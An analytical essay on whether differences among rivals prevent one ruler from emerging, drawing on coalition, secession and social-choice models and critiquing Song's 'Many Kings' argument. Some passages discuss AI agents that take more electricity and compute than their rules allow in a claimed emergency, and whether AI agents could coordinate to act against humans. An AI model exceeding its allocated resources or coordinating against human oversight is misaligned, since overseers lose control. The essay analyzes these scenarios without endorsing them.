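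Mao and Tino ran each combination of settings 20 times for 30,000 steps. They counted a hierarchy as stable if the median result was below 0.45 and the runs closely agreed. No stable hierarchy formed when u was 0.1 or less, where the result stayed above 0.9 whatever the initial spread. Outcomes were mixed when u was 0.5, and hierarchies formed reliably when it was 1 or 2. When u was 1, even an initial spread of 0.05 was enough. A wider initial spread mainly delayed the ordering, though in preliminary checks hierarchy did not last if either source of variation was missing.

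Inheritance from the stronger parent probably explains part of this result, since it makes descendants more alike unless mutation keeps adding differences. The size of the differences also matters. When the setting for how strongly capability affects the choice of speaker is 1, an agent that is 0.1 points better than two equal partners speaks 36 percent of the time, barely more than a third, while one that is a full point better speaks 58 percent of the time.

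The speakers influence the group but do not rule it, and no agent has to give up anything to subdue or govern another. The study is therefore weak evidence about sovereign rivals. Unlike the simulated agents, states don't have offspring, although unequal growth and new inventions may renew the differences among them in a similar way. Still, heterogeneity clearly helped hierarchy in this simulation, because all the differences were on a single scale on which more was always better.

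### When no one is strongest

Some strengths work only against certain opponents. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Every pair has a stronger member, but no agent is stronger than both others.

Let each agent hold 10 units. The favored side wins 80 percent of the time, a fight costs each participant 1, and the winner takes everything the loser had. If only A and B existed, A would expect 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15 from attacking, so conquest would pay. But with C present, beating B removes the rival that could keep C in check. C would then attack A, and A would win that fight only 20 percent of the time. Overall, A would expect

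0.8 × (0.2 × 30 − 1) − 1 = 3.

A therefore does better by leaving B alone and keeping its 10. Attacking C first would not help, because A would probably lose and could expect a return of only 3.6. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three stay independent. They can do so even with equal resources, whereas the three agents in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues were safe because their powers were unequal.

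The protection depends on A not being able to use B's abilities. If A could make B's soldiers fight for it, and they gave it an 80 percent chance against C, attacking B would be worth 17.4 to A, more than the 10 it started with. A ruler who can command a defeated rival's forces may therefore escape a cycle that would stop a ruler who only destroys them. But B's soldiers would have to be loyal, and A's dependence on them would give B some bargaining power.

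The three advantages should also be about equally strong. *Monitoring biodiversity on highly reactive rock-paper-scissors models* (2025) reports simulations in which three species compete for space. When the same rules applied to all three, no species stayed the most common for long. In two versions with unequal rules, one species became much more common than the others, although all three survived for the 6,000 generations shown.

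Cycles do occur among skilled competitors. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, cite programs that can beat superhuman AI players at the board game Go but lose to amateur humans. The superhuman players would beat the amateurs, so the three form a cycle. A leader can also become vulnerable by adapting to its existing rivals. *Complex competitive systems and competitive thermodynamics* (2013) describes how a new challenger with a different strength can then replace it, leading to a succession of leaders rather than a permanent one.

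But cycles seem to be uncommon in animal rankings. *The dynamics of dominance* cites a survey across many kinds of animals that found that sets of three animals consistently tend to form a simple order. Chase and Lindquist report that about half of 14 groups of hens had a cycle at some point in 12 hours of observation, but cycles generally turned back into a simple order much faster than they formed.

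Cebra and Strang explain why similar competitors should form few cycles. Part of one competitor's advantage over another comes from a difference in general ability, and part comes from how their traits interact. If all the differences among competitors shrink by half, the first part typically shrinks by half, but the second shrinks to a quarter. General ability therefore decides more of the contests as competitors become more alike. Cycles can persist if the competitors have gathered at a point where no small change in their traits improves general ability.

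In one of Cebra and Strang's simulations, based on the game of Chicken, about 10 percent of the competitive structure was cyclical in the end, but the share rose to about 40 percent when offspring differed ten times as much from their parents. This seems to conflict with Mao and Tino's finding that more variation between generations produces more hierarchy. In Mao and Tino's study, variation strengthens the hierarchy because higher capability always helps an agent become a speaker. Variation can produce cycles in Cebra and Strang's simulation because a trait's value depends on the opponent.

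Similar strength can also produce cycles by chance. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* points out that if every fight among three animals is close to a coin toss, A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A. Such a cycle gives little protection, because the next round of fights may have different winners.

### When a rival is worth more free

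A grouper could eat the small cleaner wrasse that removes parasites from its skin, but it generally lets the wrasse go. The usual explanation, which Leimar and McNamara consider reasonable, is that the grouper may need cleaning again. The two fish have complementary skills, meaning each can provide something the other lacks.

An example with invented numbers shows when this protects a weaker agent from seizure. A grows 60 units of grain a year with its own tools and 100 with tools made by B. It pays B 15 for the tools and keeps 85. A is strong enough to take over B's workshop at no cost, but it would then spend 10 a year on guards and food for B.

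If B worked just as well under guard, seizure would leave A with 90, more than A would get from trade. If forced labor made the tools only half as useful, A would harvest 80 and keep 70, so it would do better to trade. Seizure is better for A only if B's work keeps more than seven eighths of its value. A ruler can count the meters of ditch a captive digs, but will find it much harder to tell whether a captive engineer is holding back a good idea. Skills that depend on initiative or private knowledge should therefore protect their owners better than routine labor does.

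Even when A prefers to trade, its power limits what B can charge. If seizure would leave A with 70, A will pay at most 30 for the tools, although they add 40 to its harvest. For A to keep trading, B also has to be hard to replace. Leimar and McNamara note that being able to switch partners can make cheating more profitable, because a cheat can exploit one partner after another. If A could easily find another toolmaker, it might rob B and move on.

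Complementary skills are a weaker argument against lighter forms of rule. A could leave B in charge of the workshop, pay for the tools and forbid B only from arming itself or supplying A's enemies. B would keep most of its reasons to work well, so A would get almost as much from B as from a free partner. Lake describes similar partial hierarchies, and a valuable partner may even be the one a strong state most wants to control this way.

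### What kind of difference the claim needs

The cyclical example also shows why no amount of heterogeneity is sufficient by itself to prevent conquest. In each pair, the favored side wins 80 percent of the time. If we change only the pairing of A and C, so that A is the favorite, the differences between the agents are just as large, but A is now stronger than both of the others. Its expected return from attacking B rises from 3 to 17.4, and conquest becomes worthwhile.

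Differences in general strength therefore mostly count against Song's claim, especially when everyone can see them and each victory strengthens the winner. They support it in special cases, such as when there are three rivals and none is stronger than the other two combined. Differences in skill support it better when each rival has an advantage over some opponents but not others, or when a ruler could not get by force what a free partner would provide. Even then, a ruler may be able to recruit a defeated rival's soldiers or give a skilled subject enough freedom to keep working.

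## Differences in aims

Strength and skill affect what rivals can do to one another, while aims affect how much an agent loses when another makes its decisions. Many differences in aims cause no trouble under a common government. If one town prefers fish and the next prefers beef, each can eat what it likes. But a country can have only one foreign policy at a time, and usually has one currency and one legal system, so when people disagree about these, some must live with a choice they dislike.

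A common government is also cheaper, because more taxpayers share the cost of each court and ministry. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) weighs this saving against the disadvantages of disagreement. Its model includes a threshold for heterogeneity, which Song's claim lacks.

### How many governments?

In the model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position represents both location and political preferences, so people who live far apart also want different policies. Each government costs k to run, however many citizens it has, and its citizens share the cost equally. A government that suits a citizen perfectly is worth g to that citizen, and one at distance l is worth g × a × l less, where a is the weight on distance. A majority in each country puts the government in the middle.

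With N countries of equal size, distances from the government range evenly from 0 to 1/(2N), so the average is 1/(4N). The total cost of running the governments and living with unsuitable policies is

Nk + ga/(4N).

One more country adds k to the running costs but brings governments closer to their citizens. The total is lowest when

N = √(ga/4k).

If ga = 2 and k = 0.02, the efficient number of countries is 5, and the total cost is 0.20. A single government would be cheaper to run, but its policies would suit people so badly that the total cost would be 0.52. Because of the square root, the weight on disagreement has to quadruple for the efficient number of countries to double.

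Voters would not stop at five. Suppose borders change only when a majority in every affected country agrees. The stable number is then the whole number closest to

√(ga/2k),

which is 7 in the example. The two extra countries raise the total cost by only about 6 percent, so this inefficiency is small compared with that of a single government.

The loss g × a × l is the part of the cost of submission that comes from differing aims. Nobody in this model has to defeat anyone or guard a resentful province, and the citizens are individual voters. The model therefore tests only whether differences in aims could prevent a ruler from gaining power by consent.

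### Why the margins leave

The choice between one authority and two is closest to Song's question. One authority costs k + ga/4 in total and two cost 2k + ga/8, so one is better when ga is below 8k. But a single country survives a vote only if ga is no more than 4k. When ga is between 4k and 8k, a majority will break up the union even though keeping it would cost less in total.

If ga = 0.12 and k is still 0.02, splitting the world in two raises everyone's tax from 0.02 to 0.04. The two governments sit a quarter of the way in from each end of the line. People in the two outer quarters, who make up half the population, are 0.25 closer to a government than before. This is worth 0.03 to them, so they gain 0.01 after tax. The inner half are no closer on average, so they lose 0.02 on average, and those who lived right beside the old government lose 0.05. The outer quarters and a few people just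 inside them can outvote the rest, although the average person loses 0.005.

People near the center could pay those at the margins to stay, since the inner half would lose twice as much from a split as the outer half would gain. But *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2000) explains why such a deal may fail. Once the borders are settled, the half of voters farther from the government want as much compensation as possible, and the other half want none. Even a tiny cost of running the scheme breaks the tie in favor of equal taxes, with no compensation. If people at the margins foresee this, they have no reason to accept the promise. The same commitment problem stopped a disarmed rival from trusting its ruler.

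*The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) adds that a region's dislike of the central government's policies is hard to measure. Compensating regions for that dislike may also mean transferring money from poor regions to rich ones, which is hard to defend politically. An outside guarantor can make promises more credible. After separatist unrest in the German-speaking Italian province of Bolzano, Italy agreed with Austria in 1971 to give the province more autonomy and to submit disputes to the International Court of Justice. David Friedman, reviewing Alesina and Spolaore's later book for the Independent Institute, suggests that Quebec arguably received preferential treatment in exchange for staying in Canada.

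Friedman also objects that the bias toward too many countries depends on losses rising linearly with distance. If a small minority at the margins suffered very large losses, the majority might keep it in a union that left the population as a whole worse off. This is a fair objection to the efficiency result, but the minority stays only if it accepts the vote or cannot leave, and sovereign rivals have not yet agreed to be bound by a majority.

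### When the center fights back

A central government may also resist secession by force. Spolaore analyzes this case with three equally populous regions, North, Center and South. Suppose a separate government costs 30 per head and a shared one costs 10. The union follows the Center's preferred policy, which makes people in the other two regions worse off by 25 each. They save only 20 by sharing a government, so they have a net loss of 5 each and want to leave. The union is still worth keeping overall, because the Center's gain of 20 is larger than the other regions' combined loss of 10.

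If the Center fights, and the odds follow the ratio form with m = 1, the outer regions break away with probability one third, and the two sides together spend about two thirds of what the union was worth. If the loss from unsuitable policies rises from 25 to 30, the odds become even, and at 40 the outer regions win two times out of three. Larger differences in aims therefore make the union less likely to survive even when the Center fights to keep it, because the outer regions have more to fight for.

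The Center's effort depends on what it would save by keeping the union, and holding the defeated regions afterwards costs it nothing extra. If those regions kept resisting, some of their loss would become a cost of rule for the Center.

### Rulers who need few supporters

A ruler who collects taxes for personal gain has less reason to care about distant subjects. Suppose such rulers divide the world between them, and each must keep a certain share of its subjects above a minimum level of well-being to stay in power. The cheapest subjects to satisfy are those nearest the government. If the required share is q, the last person who matters lives q/(2N) away, and taxes must be low enough to satisfy that person. Disagreement then costs the rulers ga × q/(2N) in lost taxes, in addition to the Nk they spend on government, and their combined income is highest when

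N = √(qga/2k).

The table shows the nearest practical number of states for ga = 2 and k = 0.02.

| Share of subjects a ruler must satisfy | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1 |
| 10 percent | 2 |
| 50 percent | 5 |
| 100 percent | 7 |

Rulers who need the support of less than half their subjects therefore create fewer and larger states than would be efficient, and *On the Number and Size of Nations* concludes that democratization leads to secessions. The last row corresponds to the point in Friedman's review that if any discontented subject might overthrow the ruler, the ruler has to satisfy everyone, so dictatorship produces the same small states as democracy.

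People's aims are equally diverse in all four rows, but only some subjects can make their losses matter to the ruler.

The calculation also assumes that territory ends up with the rulers who value it most, as if they could buy and sell provinces freely. Two dictators might earn more in total from a merger, but only one could stay in power, and the other would need a credible promise of compensation. Rival rulers may therefore remain separate even when they care nothing about their subjects' aims.

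### Adding danger and trade

In their 2000 paper, Alesina and Spolaore add international conflict to the model. People meet at random, and a meeting between citizens of different countries turns into a conflict with probability p. In a peaceful meeting each person gets e. In a conflict the two divide the same total according to how much their countries spend on arms. The stable number of countries becomes

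√((ga − pe)/2k).

With the earlier values, the number of countries falls from seven to five when pe is 1, and a single country can survive a vote once pe reaches 1.92. Citizens of a large country meet fewer foreigners and pay less per head for defense, so they have a reason to accept policies they dislike when they face danger, much as Hobbes's individuals do.

A safer world may therefore contain more countries and more conflict. If e is 2 and p falls from 0.92 to 0.82, the stable number of countries rises from two to three. Conflicts then make up 55 percent of all meetings, up from 46 percent, because more meetings are between foreigners. Military spending per head rises by about a fifth. These values are extreme, and the result reverses when countries are small to begin with. Alesina and Spolaore think the mechanism may help explain why the end of the Cold War brought new countries and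 local wars but only a modest fall in military spending. They acknowledge leaving out alliances, which can protect a small country without a merger.

Trade similarly reduces the value of size, because a large home market matters less to firms that can sell abroad. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, note that Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 people, had the highest income per person in the world in 2000. Between 1946 and 2002, the number of independent countries rose from 76 to 193 and trade also became freer, though decolonization and the collapse of the Soviet Union had other causes too.

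The nineteenth century doesn't fit this pattern. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, point out that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 between 1830 and 1914, during the first great expansion of world trade. One possible reason is that merging was then a practical way to remove trade barriers, which governments can now remove by treaty. Conquest presumably also accounts for much of the fall. The effect of trade on the number of states therefore seems to depend on whether states can open their borders without giving up their independence.

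### Measuring differences in aims

Desmet, Le Breton and colleagues (2011), in *The stability and breakup of nations*, tested the tradeoff on European data. They used genetic distance as a proxy for how much populations differ in what they want from government, reasoning that populations which mixed more in the past are both genetically closer and culturally more alike. They do not claim that genes cause political preferences.

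To check this, Desmet and colleagues compared genetic distances between 14 European countries with differences in those countries' answers to 430 survey questions about life, family, religion and morals. The correlation was 0.56, and it was still 0.28 after they controlled for language and geography. Genetic distance is therefore an informative but rough proxy. Many of the survey questions also have little to do with government.

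In Desmet and colleagues' model, people value public services less the more they differ from their fellow citizens. The parameter δ sets the size of this effect, and a lower δ means that differences matter more. The researchers found that Europe's existing borders were stable against the changes they considered when δ was between 0.0284 and 0.147. Below that range, the Basque Country was the first region to secede, followed by Scotland. Above it, Austria and Switzerland were the first of 231 pairs of countries to unite.

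They then applied the same range to Yugoslavia, assuming that Serbia would never leave but any other republic could leave alone. At each step, the republic with the most to gain left. The table gives that gain as a percentage of income when it left.

| Republic | Differences matter least (δ = 0.147) | Differences matter most (δ = 0.0284) | Declared independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Leaves first, gains 2.0 | Leaves second, gains 7.9 | June 1991 |
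| Croatia | Leaves second, gains 1.1 | Leaves first, gains 8.5 | June 1991 |
| Bosnia | Stays | Leaves third, gains 11.7 | April 1992 |
| Macedonia | Stays | Leaves fourth, gains 10.0 | September 1991 |
| Montenegro | Stays | Stays | 2006 |

The cultural distances among the republics were ordinary, similar on average to the distance between Belgium and France. But when Desmet and colleagues set these distances to zero, no republic wanted to leave. Differences in wealth and population mostly determined the order of departure, and Slovenia was by far the richest republic. Rich regions pay for redistribution to poor ones, so they can have a reason to leave even if they agree with the rest of the country about everything else.

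This is some of the best quantitative support for the idea that differences in aims can break up a common authority. But it covers only one country, and the result was close. With economic data from 1984 alone, Yugoslavia stayed together in the model when cultural differences mattered least. The model also leaves out some groups' violent resistance to the new borders.

Another of their calculations makes it harder to infer from today's borders that European countries differ too much to unite. They compared all 678,570 ways of dividing 11 western European countries into one or more unions. Complete independence gave the highest total welfare when δ was below about 0.041, and a single union of all 11 did when δ was above it. About nine tenths of the range of δ values that fits the existing map lies above 0.041, where no two countries would agree to merge even though a union of all 11 would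 give them higher total welfare. Separate states may therefore persist because nobody can organize the larger union, rather than because their aims are too far apart.

The countries would also gain unequally. Desmet and colleagues estimate that a full political union of 14 European Union members, with common taxes, would bring Portugal a gain equal to 13.1 percent of its income, but Germany only 0.3 percent. Greece, though poorer than Portugal, would gain less because it is culturally more distant from the other members. The most powerful member may thus have the least to gain from a union, unless it can dictate the terms.

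Evidence for the savings side of the tradeoff is mixed. Larger countries spend a smaller share of their income on government, but Friedman notes that defense, where one would most expect savings from size, shows no statistically significant reduction in spending per head. Lower unit costs might also lead a country to buy more defense, so spending is a poor measure of the saving. *The Topography of Nations* (Allen, 2023) approximates European borders well using conditions for the efficient transportation of resources, but several different political theories lead to the same conditions, so the fit does not identify why the borders are there.

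### Ruling agents with different aims

A common authority can set policy on some matters and leave others to its members. In Spolaore's three-region example, people in an outer region save 20 in the union and lose 25. If schools and official languages account for 15 of the loss but only 5 of the savings, letting each region decide these matters means an outer region saves 15 and loses 10, so it now prefers to stay. Giving the regions half of every kind of decision would not work, because an outer region would then save 10 and lose 12.5. Local control reduces the losses from submission most effectively on matters where people disagree strongly but save little by acting together.

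Federal bargains such as the American one rely partly on this. But regional governments can also give separatists an organization and a budget. Some scholars think federal institutions made it easier for Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union to break up. In an earlier model that Spolaore describes, giving regions more power reduces their incentive to secede only when they already have a lot. In a highly centralized state, a small increase in regional power may make secession more attractive.

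A leader can also adjust its own policy to suit its followers. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence* (Kikuchi and Liu, 2023) describes two superpowers that each offer membership of a club, such as a payment system or a development bank. Small countries prefer a club whose rules are close to their own preferences, and each new member reduces the cost for the others. A superpower may therefore move its rules away from its own preferences to attract more members. Followers then lose less, but the leader has to accept rules it likes less, and small countries can still join neither club. The leader has more reason to make such concessions when a rival superpower is competing for members, but also less chance of leading everyone.

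Rulers have also tried to change what their subjects want. Spolaore argues that democratization gave governments a stronger reason to make their populations more alike, through education, propaganda or repression, because they could no longer ignore people who disagreed. In the example with ga = 0.12, a government would have to reduce the weight on disagreement by a third, to 0.08, before a union could survive a vote. Aims can also shift without anyone planning it. Religion once helped determine borders in the Low Countries, but the division between Dutch and French speakers later became more important.

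If such a policy succeeds, later generations lose less by submitting and are easier to rule. It does much less to reduce the losses of a rival that has to decide now whether to submit. An agent that cares about its language or religion may consider losing that attachment one of the worst consequences of being ruled, even if its descendants would not mind. Expected assimilation can therefore make a hierarchy harder to establish and easier to maintain. The ruler also has to hold the territory until people's aims have changed, and repression may strengthen the differences it is meant to remove.

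Finally, a ruler who wants only tribute may have no reason to change its subjects' way of life. The Ottoman Empire was able to tolerate very diverse minorities, which Spolaore attributes to its autocratic government. Suppose A wants 10 units of grain from B each year, and B would give up 30 to keep its own laws and religion. If A takes the grain and also imposes its laws and religion, B loses the equivalent of 40 units. If A takes only the grain, B loses 10, though A may demand more later. A gives up nothing it values by making this concession, so the difference in their aims makes B easier to rule. If A also wanted to spread its religion, it would have to sacrifice that aim to make the concession, and B would have more reason to resist.

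## Differences in judgment about who should decide

Two agents can want the same thing and still disagree about which of them is entitled to decide how to get it. For example, two surgeons who both want a patient to live may dispute who is in charge of the operation. Song regards such disagreement, rather than a difference in aims, as the main obstacle to a single ruler, because the agents would first have to agree on whose judgment counts.

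### Song's argument

*The Many Kings Problem* gives the example of AI agents that share electricity and computing power under fixed rules. One group of agents correctly concludes that its task is vital to everyone's survival, so it takes more than the rules allow. The others may accept that it was right and still ask who may declare an emergency, who reviews the decision afterwards and whether it sets a precedent.

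Song sorts disputes about who should decide into four questions: where authority begins, who may suspend the ordinary rules, whose reading governs when rules conflict, and what ends a challenge. Song argues that these questions can't be settled by evidence, because every answer depends on a prior commitment about value, identity or authority. If one agent believes the founders' rules bind everyone and another believes the best performer should decide, each will judge the other's arguments by its own standard.

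Agents with different designs and training will start from different commitments, and Song expects them to disagree even about what counts as evidence. Song thinks changing an agent's design until it agreed would replace the agent rather than correct it. Greater capability doesn't settle these disagreements, because although it lets agents carry out agreed rules with fewer errors, it also lets each agent build a better case for its own reading of the rules.

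Competition then preserves the disagreement. To act, an agent has to stop asking for reasons at some point. Song uses the term "non-computable commitment" for a commitment that an agent keeps despite new evidence, better arguments or changed incentives, and gives religion as the main human precedent. A faction with such a commitment is hard to split, because its members don't reopen the question whenever a rival makes a good argument or a generous offer. Factions that remain open to persuasion tend to fragment or join the committed ones. Some agents may recognize that their commitment goes beyond the evidence, but keep it because it holds their coalition together.

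This last step is questionable because, if agents keep a commitment for its usefulness, a rival can try to make abandoning it more useful. Song replies in effect that the commitment benefits agents over many disputes, so they won't abandon it to gain an advantage in one. That would explain why a faction refuses a small bribe, but not why it would refuse an offer worth more than the commitment's total benefit.

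### The discursive dilemma

Song cites a theorem to show that more intelligence would not resolve these disputes. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) ask how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one consistent set.

Suppose three agents have to decide whether an operator may break the rules now. They agree that it may if two statements are true: there is an emergency (P), and operators have the right to suspend the rules in an emergency (Q).

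| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority rejects "P and Q". The operator may act if the agents vote on P and Q separately and draw the conclusion from those results, but not if they vote directly on the conclusion.

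Voting on the premises can give a different result from voting on the conclusion, even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay raise to buy a safety device. Majorities think that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase.

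The theorem says that the problem is not limited to majority voting. For any group of two or more agents that judges P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: the result does not depend on which agent holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the same rule applies to every statement, and the result for a statement depends only on who accepts it.
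- Collective rationality: the group accepts every statement or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted.

The table above is enough to prove this for three agents. Two agents accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". Because the three statements have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat them alike. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it has to accept "P and Q", since it must accept either "P and Q" or "not both". But "P and Q" implies P, which it has rejected.

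The theorem doesn't establish how often such contradictions occur. Each of three agents can hold one of four combinations of views on P and Q, which makes 64 possible cases. If all are equally likely, majority voting produces a contradiction in 6 of them, or about 9 percent. The figure approaches 25 percent as the group grows.

Some groups never reach contradictory majority judgments, even if their members disagree a great deal. Suppose we can line up an odd number of agents so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The middle agent is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments are as consistent as that agent's own. Agents that differ only in how strictly they read the rules might fit this pattern. Song's argument therefore needs agents that disagree in several unrelated ways.

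### What the theorem leaves open

Rule by one agent satisfies every condition except anonymity. If the group always adopts Agent 1's judgments, the group's judgments will be consistent because Agent 1's are. List and Pettit list this as one way around their result, and suggest that company directors often have a limited version of such authority.

Later theorems do not require anonymity, and their conclusion is stronger. For many sets of connected statements, a group that decides each statement separately and always reaches complete and consistent judgments must either ignore its members' views or copy one member's. If anything, this gives agents that need consistent decisions a reason to accept a ruler.

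Song goes beyond the theorem in concluding that no procedure can respect every agent's judgment, be consistent and avoid making one agent a dictator. The three agents could vote on P and Q separately and accept whatever follows. This treats them equally and avoids contradictions, but it violates systematicity because they don't vote on "P and Q" itself. They would still have to agree on which statements are the premises, and List and Pettit acknowledge that people often disagree about this.

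The agents could also accept a statement only if more than two thirds of them support it, which is enough to prevent contradictions when there are three questions. In the example, no statement has that much support, so the group decides nothing. This resembles the deadlock Song predicts, but it results from the voting rule the agents chose.

Agents can also agree on a ruler for different reasons. Suppose one agent thinks A should rule because A founded the order, another because A performs best, and a third because the previous ruler chose A. If each rejects the other two reasons, no reason has majority support. But all three conclude that A should rule, so their disagreement about what gives a ruler authority does not prevent them from obeying A.

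In the coalition models, a group with more than half of the power can impose its decision on the rest, whereas Song's argument about human survival assumes that AI agents would need unanimity to act against humans. The theorem also doesn't apply to conquest, because a conqueror doesn't need to combine its rivals' judgments with its own.

Song's more general argument, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is stronger. Agents that would all benefit from having a ruler still have to settle who it will be, and each may assess the candidates by standards that the others reject. If they ask a judge to choose, they first have to agree on the judge. They may therefore be unable to agree by argument alone, but they could still come to obey the same ruler in some other way.

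### Obeying a ruler whose title is in dispute

The economist Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) studied how people coordinate when they cannot communicate. He asked people, mostly in New Haven, where and when they would meet someone in New York City if the two had not arranged a place or time. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling calls such an answer a focal point. People choose it because they expect others to choose it, even if it has no other advantage.

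Focal points can also work when people's interests conflict. In one of Schelling's games, three players hold the letters A, B and C, and each writes down all three letters in some order. If the lists match, the player whose letter comes first gets $3, the next gets $2 and the last gets $1. Otherwise nobody gets anything. If the players chose at random, their lists would match once in 36 tries, and each would win less than 6 cents on average. Alphabetical order is the obvious choice, so the player with C has good reason to accept last place, even without believing that A deserves to be first.

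Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) applies this idea to government. Suppose two agents want an asset worth 99. If only one claims it, that agent gets 99 and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, each loses 1. When nothing indicates who should claim it, in one equilibrium each agent claims it 99 percent of the time and gains nothing on average.

Now suppose that each expects the other to follow a certain arbiter. If the arbiter awards the asset to one of them, the other does best to defer, since it would lose 1 by claiming the asset too, so the arbiter needs no police. A leader whom everyone recognizes could settle all such disputes and use this power for personal gain. Myerson connects this with David Hume's view that political power rests on common recognition and does not require prior consent.

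An agent may therefore obey a ruler it considers a usurper because it expects everyone else to obey. The agents still disagree about the ruler's right to rule, but their disagreement no longer affects what they do.

A ruler can settle disputes this way only if agents don't gain by defying the ruler's decision. In Myerson's game, if both agents claim the asset, both lose. If a fight instead gave each an even chance of winning it, each agent's expected payoff would be 49.5 before subtracting losses from the fight. The agent that the arbiter decided against would then defy the decision unless those losses exceeded 49.5. Heavy losses from conflict can therefore help keep a disputed ruler in power.

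Differences in judgment can also stop agents from finding the same focal point. Schelling notes that ordinary people lost in a circular area may head for its center, but only people who know mathematics would expect to meet at the center of gravity of an irregular one. Agents that process information in different ways might each find a different candidate obvious. Myerson similarly observes that a society can strengthen its own authorities by treating its principles of justice as universal, but this makes it harder for its members to recognize the authorities of other societies. These observations support Song's claim better than the theorem does.

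The number of similar candidates matters too. In one of Schelling's tests, people tried to choose the same meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads. All eleven who chose the house met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. By analogy, several similar contenders may all fail to attract general obedience, while a single conspicuous leader could succeed.

Song uses focal points to explain why AI agents might keep humans as judges. Agents that can't settle a dispute themselves may accept an outsider's decision as final because they all expect one another to do so. But if they can converge on a human judge, they might also converge on one of themselves. Song answers that humans created the first AI systems, and no later achievement can change that. But some other fact, such as one agent's victory in an early conflict, could be just as conspicuous. Rivals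 may prefer an outsider because it has less power to exploit them, but then they defer because submitting to it is less risky, not because their disagreement is unresolvable.

### Refusing to yield

Song's claim that stubborn factions do well draws on Schelling's analysis of commitment. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) shows how negotiators can gain by giving up some of their options. For example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house might make a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

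Schelling adds that intelligence and skill in debate are not always advantages in bargaining. An opponent who cannot understand a threat, or is too obstinate to heed it, may be harder to coerce than a reasonable one. This fits Song's view that more capable agents do not necessarily settle disputes more easily.

However, commitment can destroy a rival's independence as well as protect it. Suppose again that A and B hold 50 each, and that A expects to end a war with 40 and B with nothing. A would rather keep its 50 than fight, so B can ignore its demands. Now suppose A publicly promises to attack unless B submits, and would lose 15 in its dealings with other rivals if it broke this promise. Backing down would leave A with 35, so it would rather fight. B then does better to submit if it can keep even a small part of what it has.

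B can prevent this by committing first, for example by giving its forces irrevocable orders to resist. A then gains nothing by threatening B, because B can no longer give in. The table shows the four possible results.

| | B can still submit | B has committed itself to resist |
|---|---|---|
| A has not committed itself to attack | Both keep 50 | Both keep 50 |
| A has committed itself to attack | B submits | War, worth 40 to A and nothing to B |

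The side that commits first and makes its commitment known has the advantage. If each side commits before learning what the other has done, they end up in a war that neither wanted. Schelling repeatedly warns of stalemate when both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions.

This weakens Song's argument that competition favors committed factions. Committed factions do well against flexible rivals but badly against one another. As they become more common, they meet one another more often, and being willing to yield becomes more valuable, as in the Hawk-Dove game. A mixture of committed and flexible factions therefore seems more likely than a world in which nobody yields.

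Whether a commitment hinders hierarchy also depends on its content. A faction whose members can't be argued out of believing their leader should rule everyone may be very stable, but it does little to prevent a hierarchy.

Better arguments can also help end a dispute. Schelling points out that a negotiator can release an opponent from a commitment by showing that the commitment is ambiguous or that a concession would be consistent with it. If a faction has sworn to obey only the founders' rules, a clever advocate might find a reading of those rules that allows the faction to accept a new ruler. Song expects capable agents to use their skill to defend their positions, but agents that want to give up a position could use the same skill to justify doing so.

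### Testing the argument

Song predicts that AI agents will settle routine disputes among themselves more often than disputes about exceptions, the meaning of rules or final authority. The closer a dispute gets to who has that authority, the more often Song expects them to appeal to outsiders. Song also expects greater capability to reduce errors without ending these appeals, and committed factions to be more stable than uncommitted ones.

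Song sees early signs of this pattern on online platforms, where automated systems handle most cases but review boards and courts handle some of the hardest. But Song doesn't name any platforms or count cases. Song also describes platforms that narrow their review boards' powers and decline to follow the boards' recommendations. A company that can do this still controls its platform, so the example doesn't show a lack of hierarchy.

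Song also lists four observations that would substantially weaken the theory. The table adds the evidence that each would need.

| Observation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Disputes about authority decline for years among diverse agents that do not become more alike | A record of disputes by type, and a measure of diversity that does not depend on how often the agents disagree |
| The concentration of capability or force is enough to predict whether disputes end | Many comparable groups, with separate measures of power and of the cost of settling disputes |
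| Committed factions are less stable than flexible ones | Experiments that vary commitment, repeated with agents of different designs |
| Agents converge on one view of authority without coercion or the elimination of rival designs | Cases in which the agents could have refused and still differed afterwards |

The experiment on commitment is probably the easiest to run. Researchers could train some groups of agents never to change their view of who has the final say, leave other groups open to persuasion, and offer members of every group rewards for defecting. They should also vary how often committed groups meet one another, since commitment may help only while it is rare.

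Disputes might decline because the agents have come to agree, or because they obey a ruler they consider illegitimate and see no point in objecting. In the second case, a stable hierarchy would have formed without agreement about authority. Researchers would therefore need to record who obeys whom, as well as who complains.

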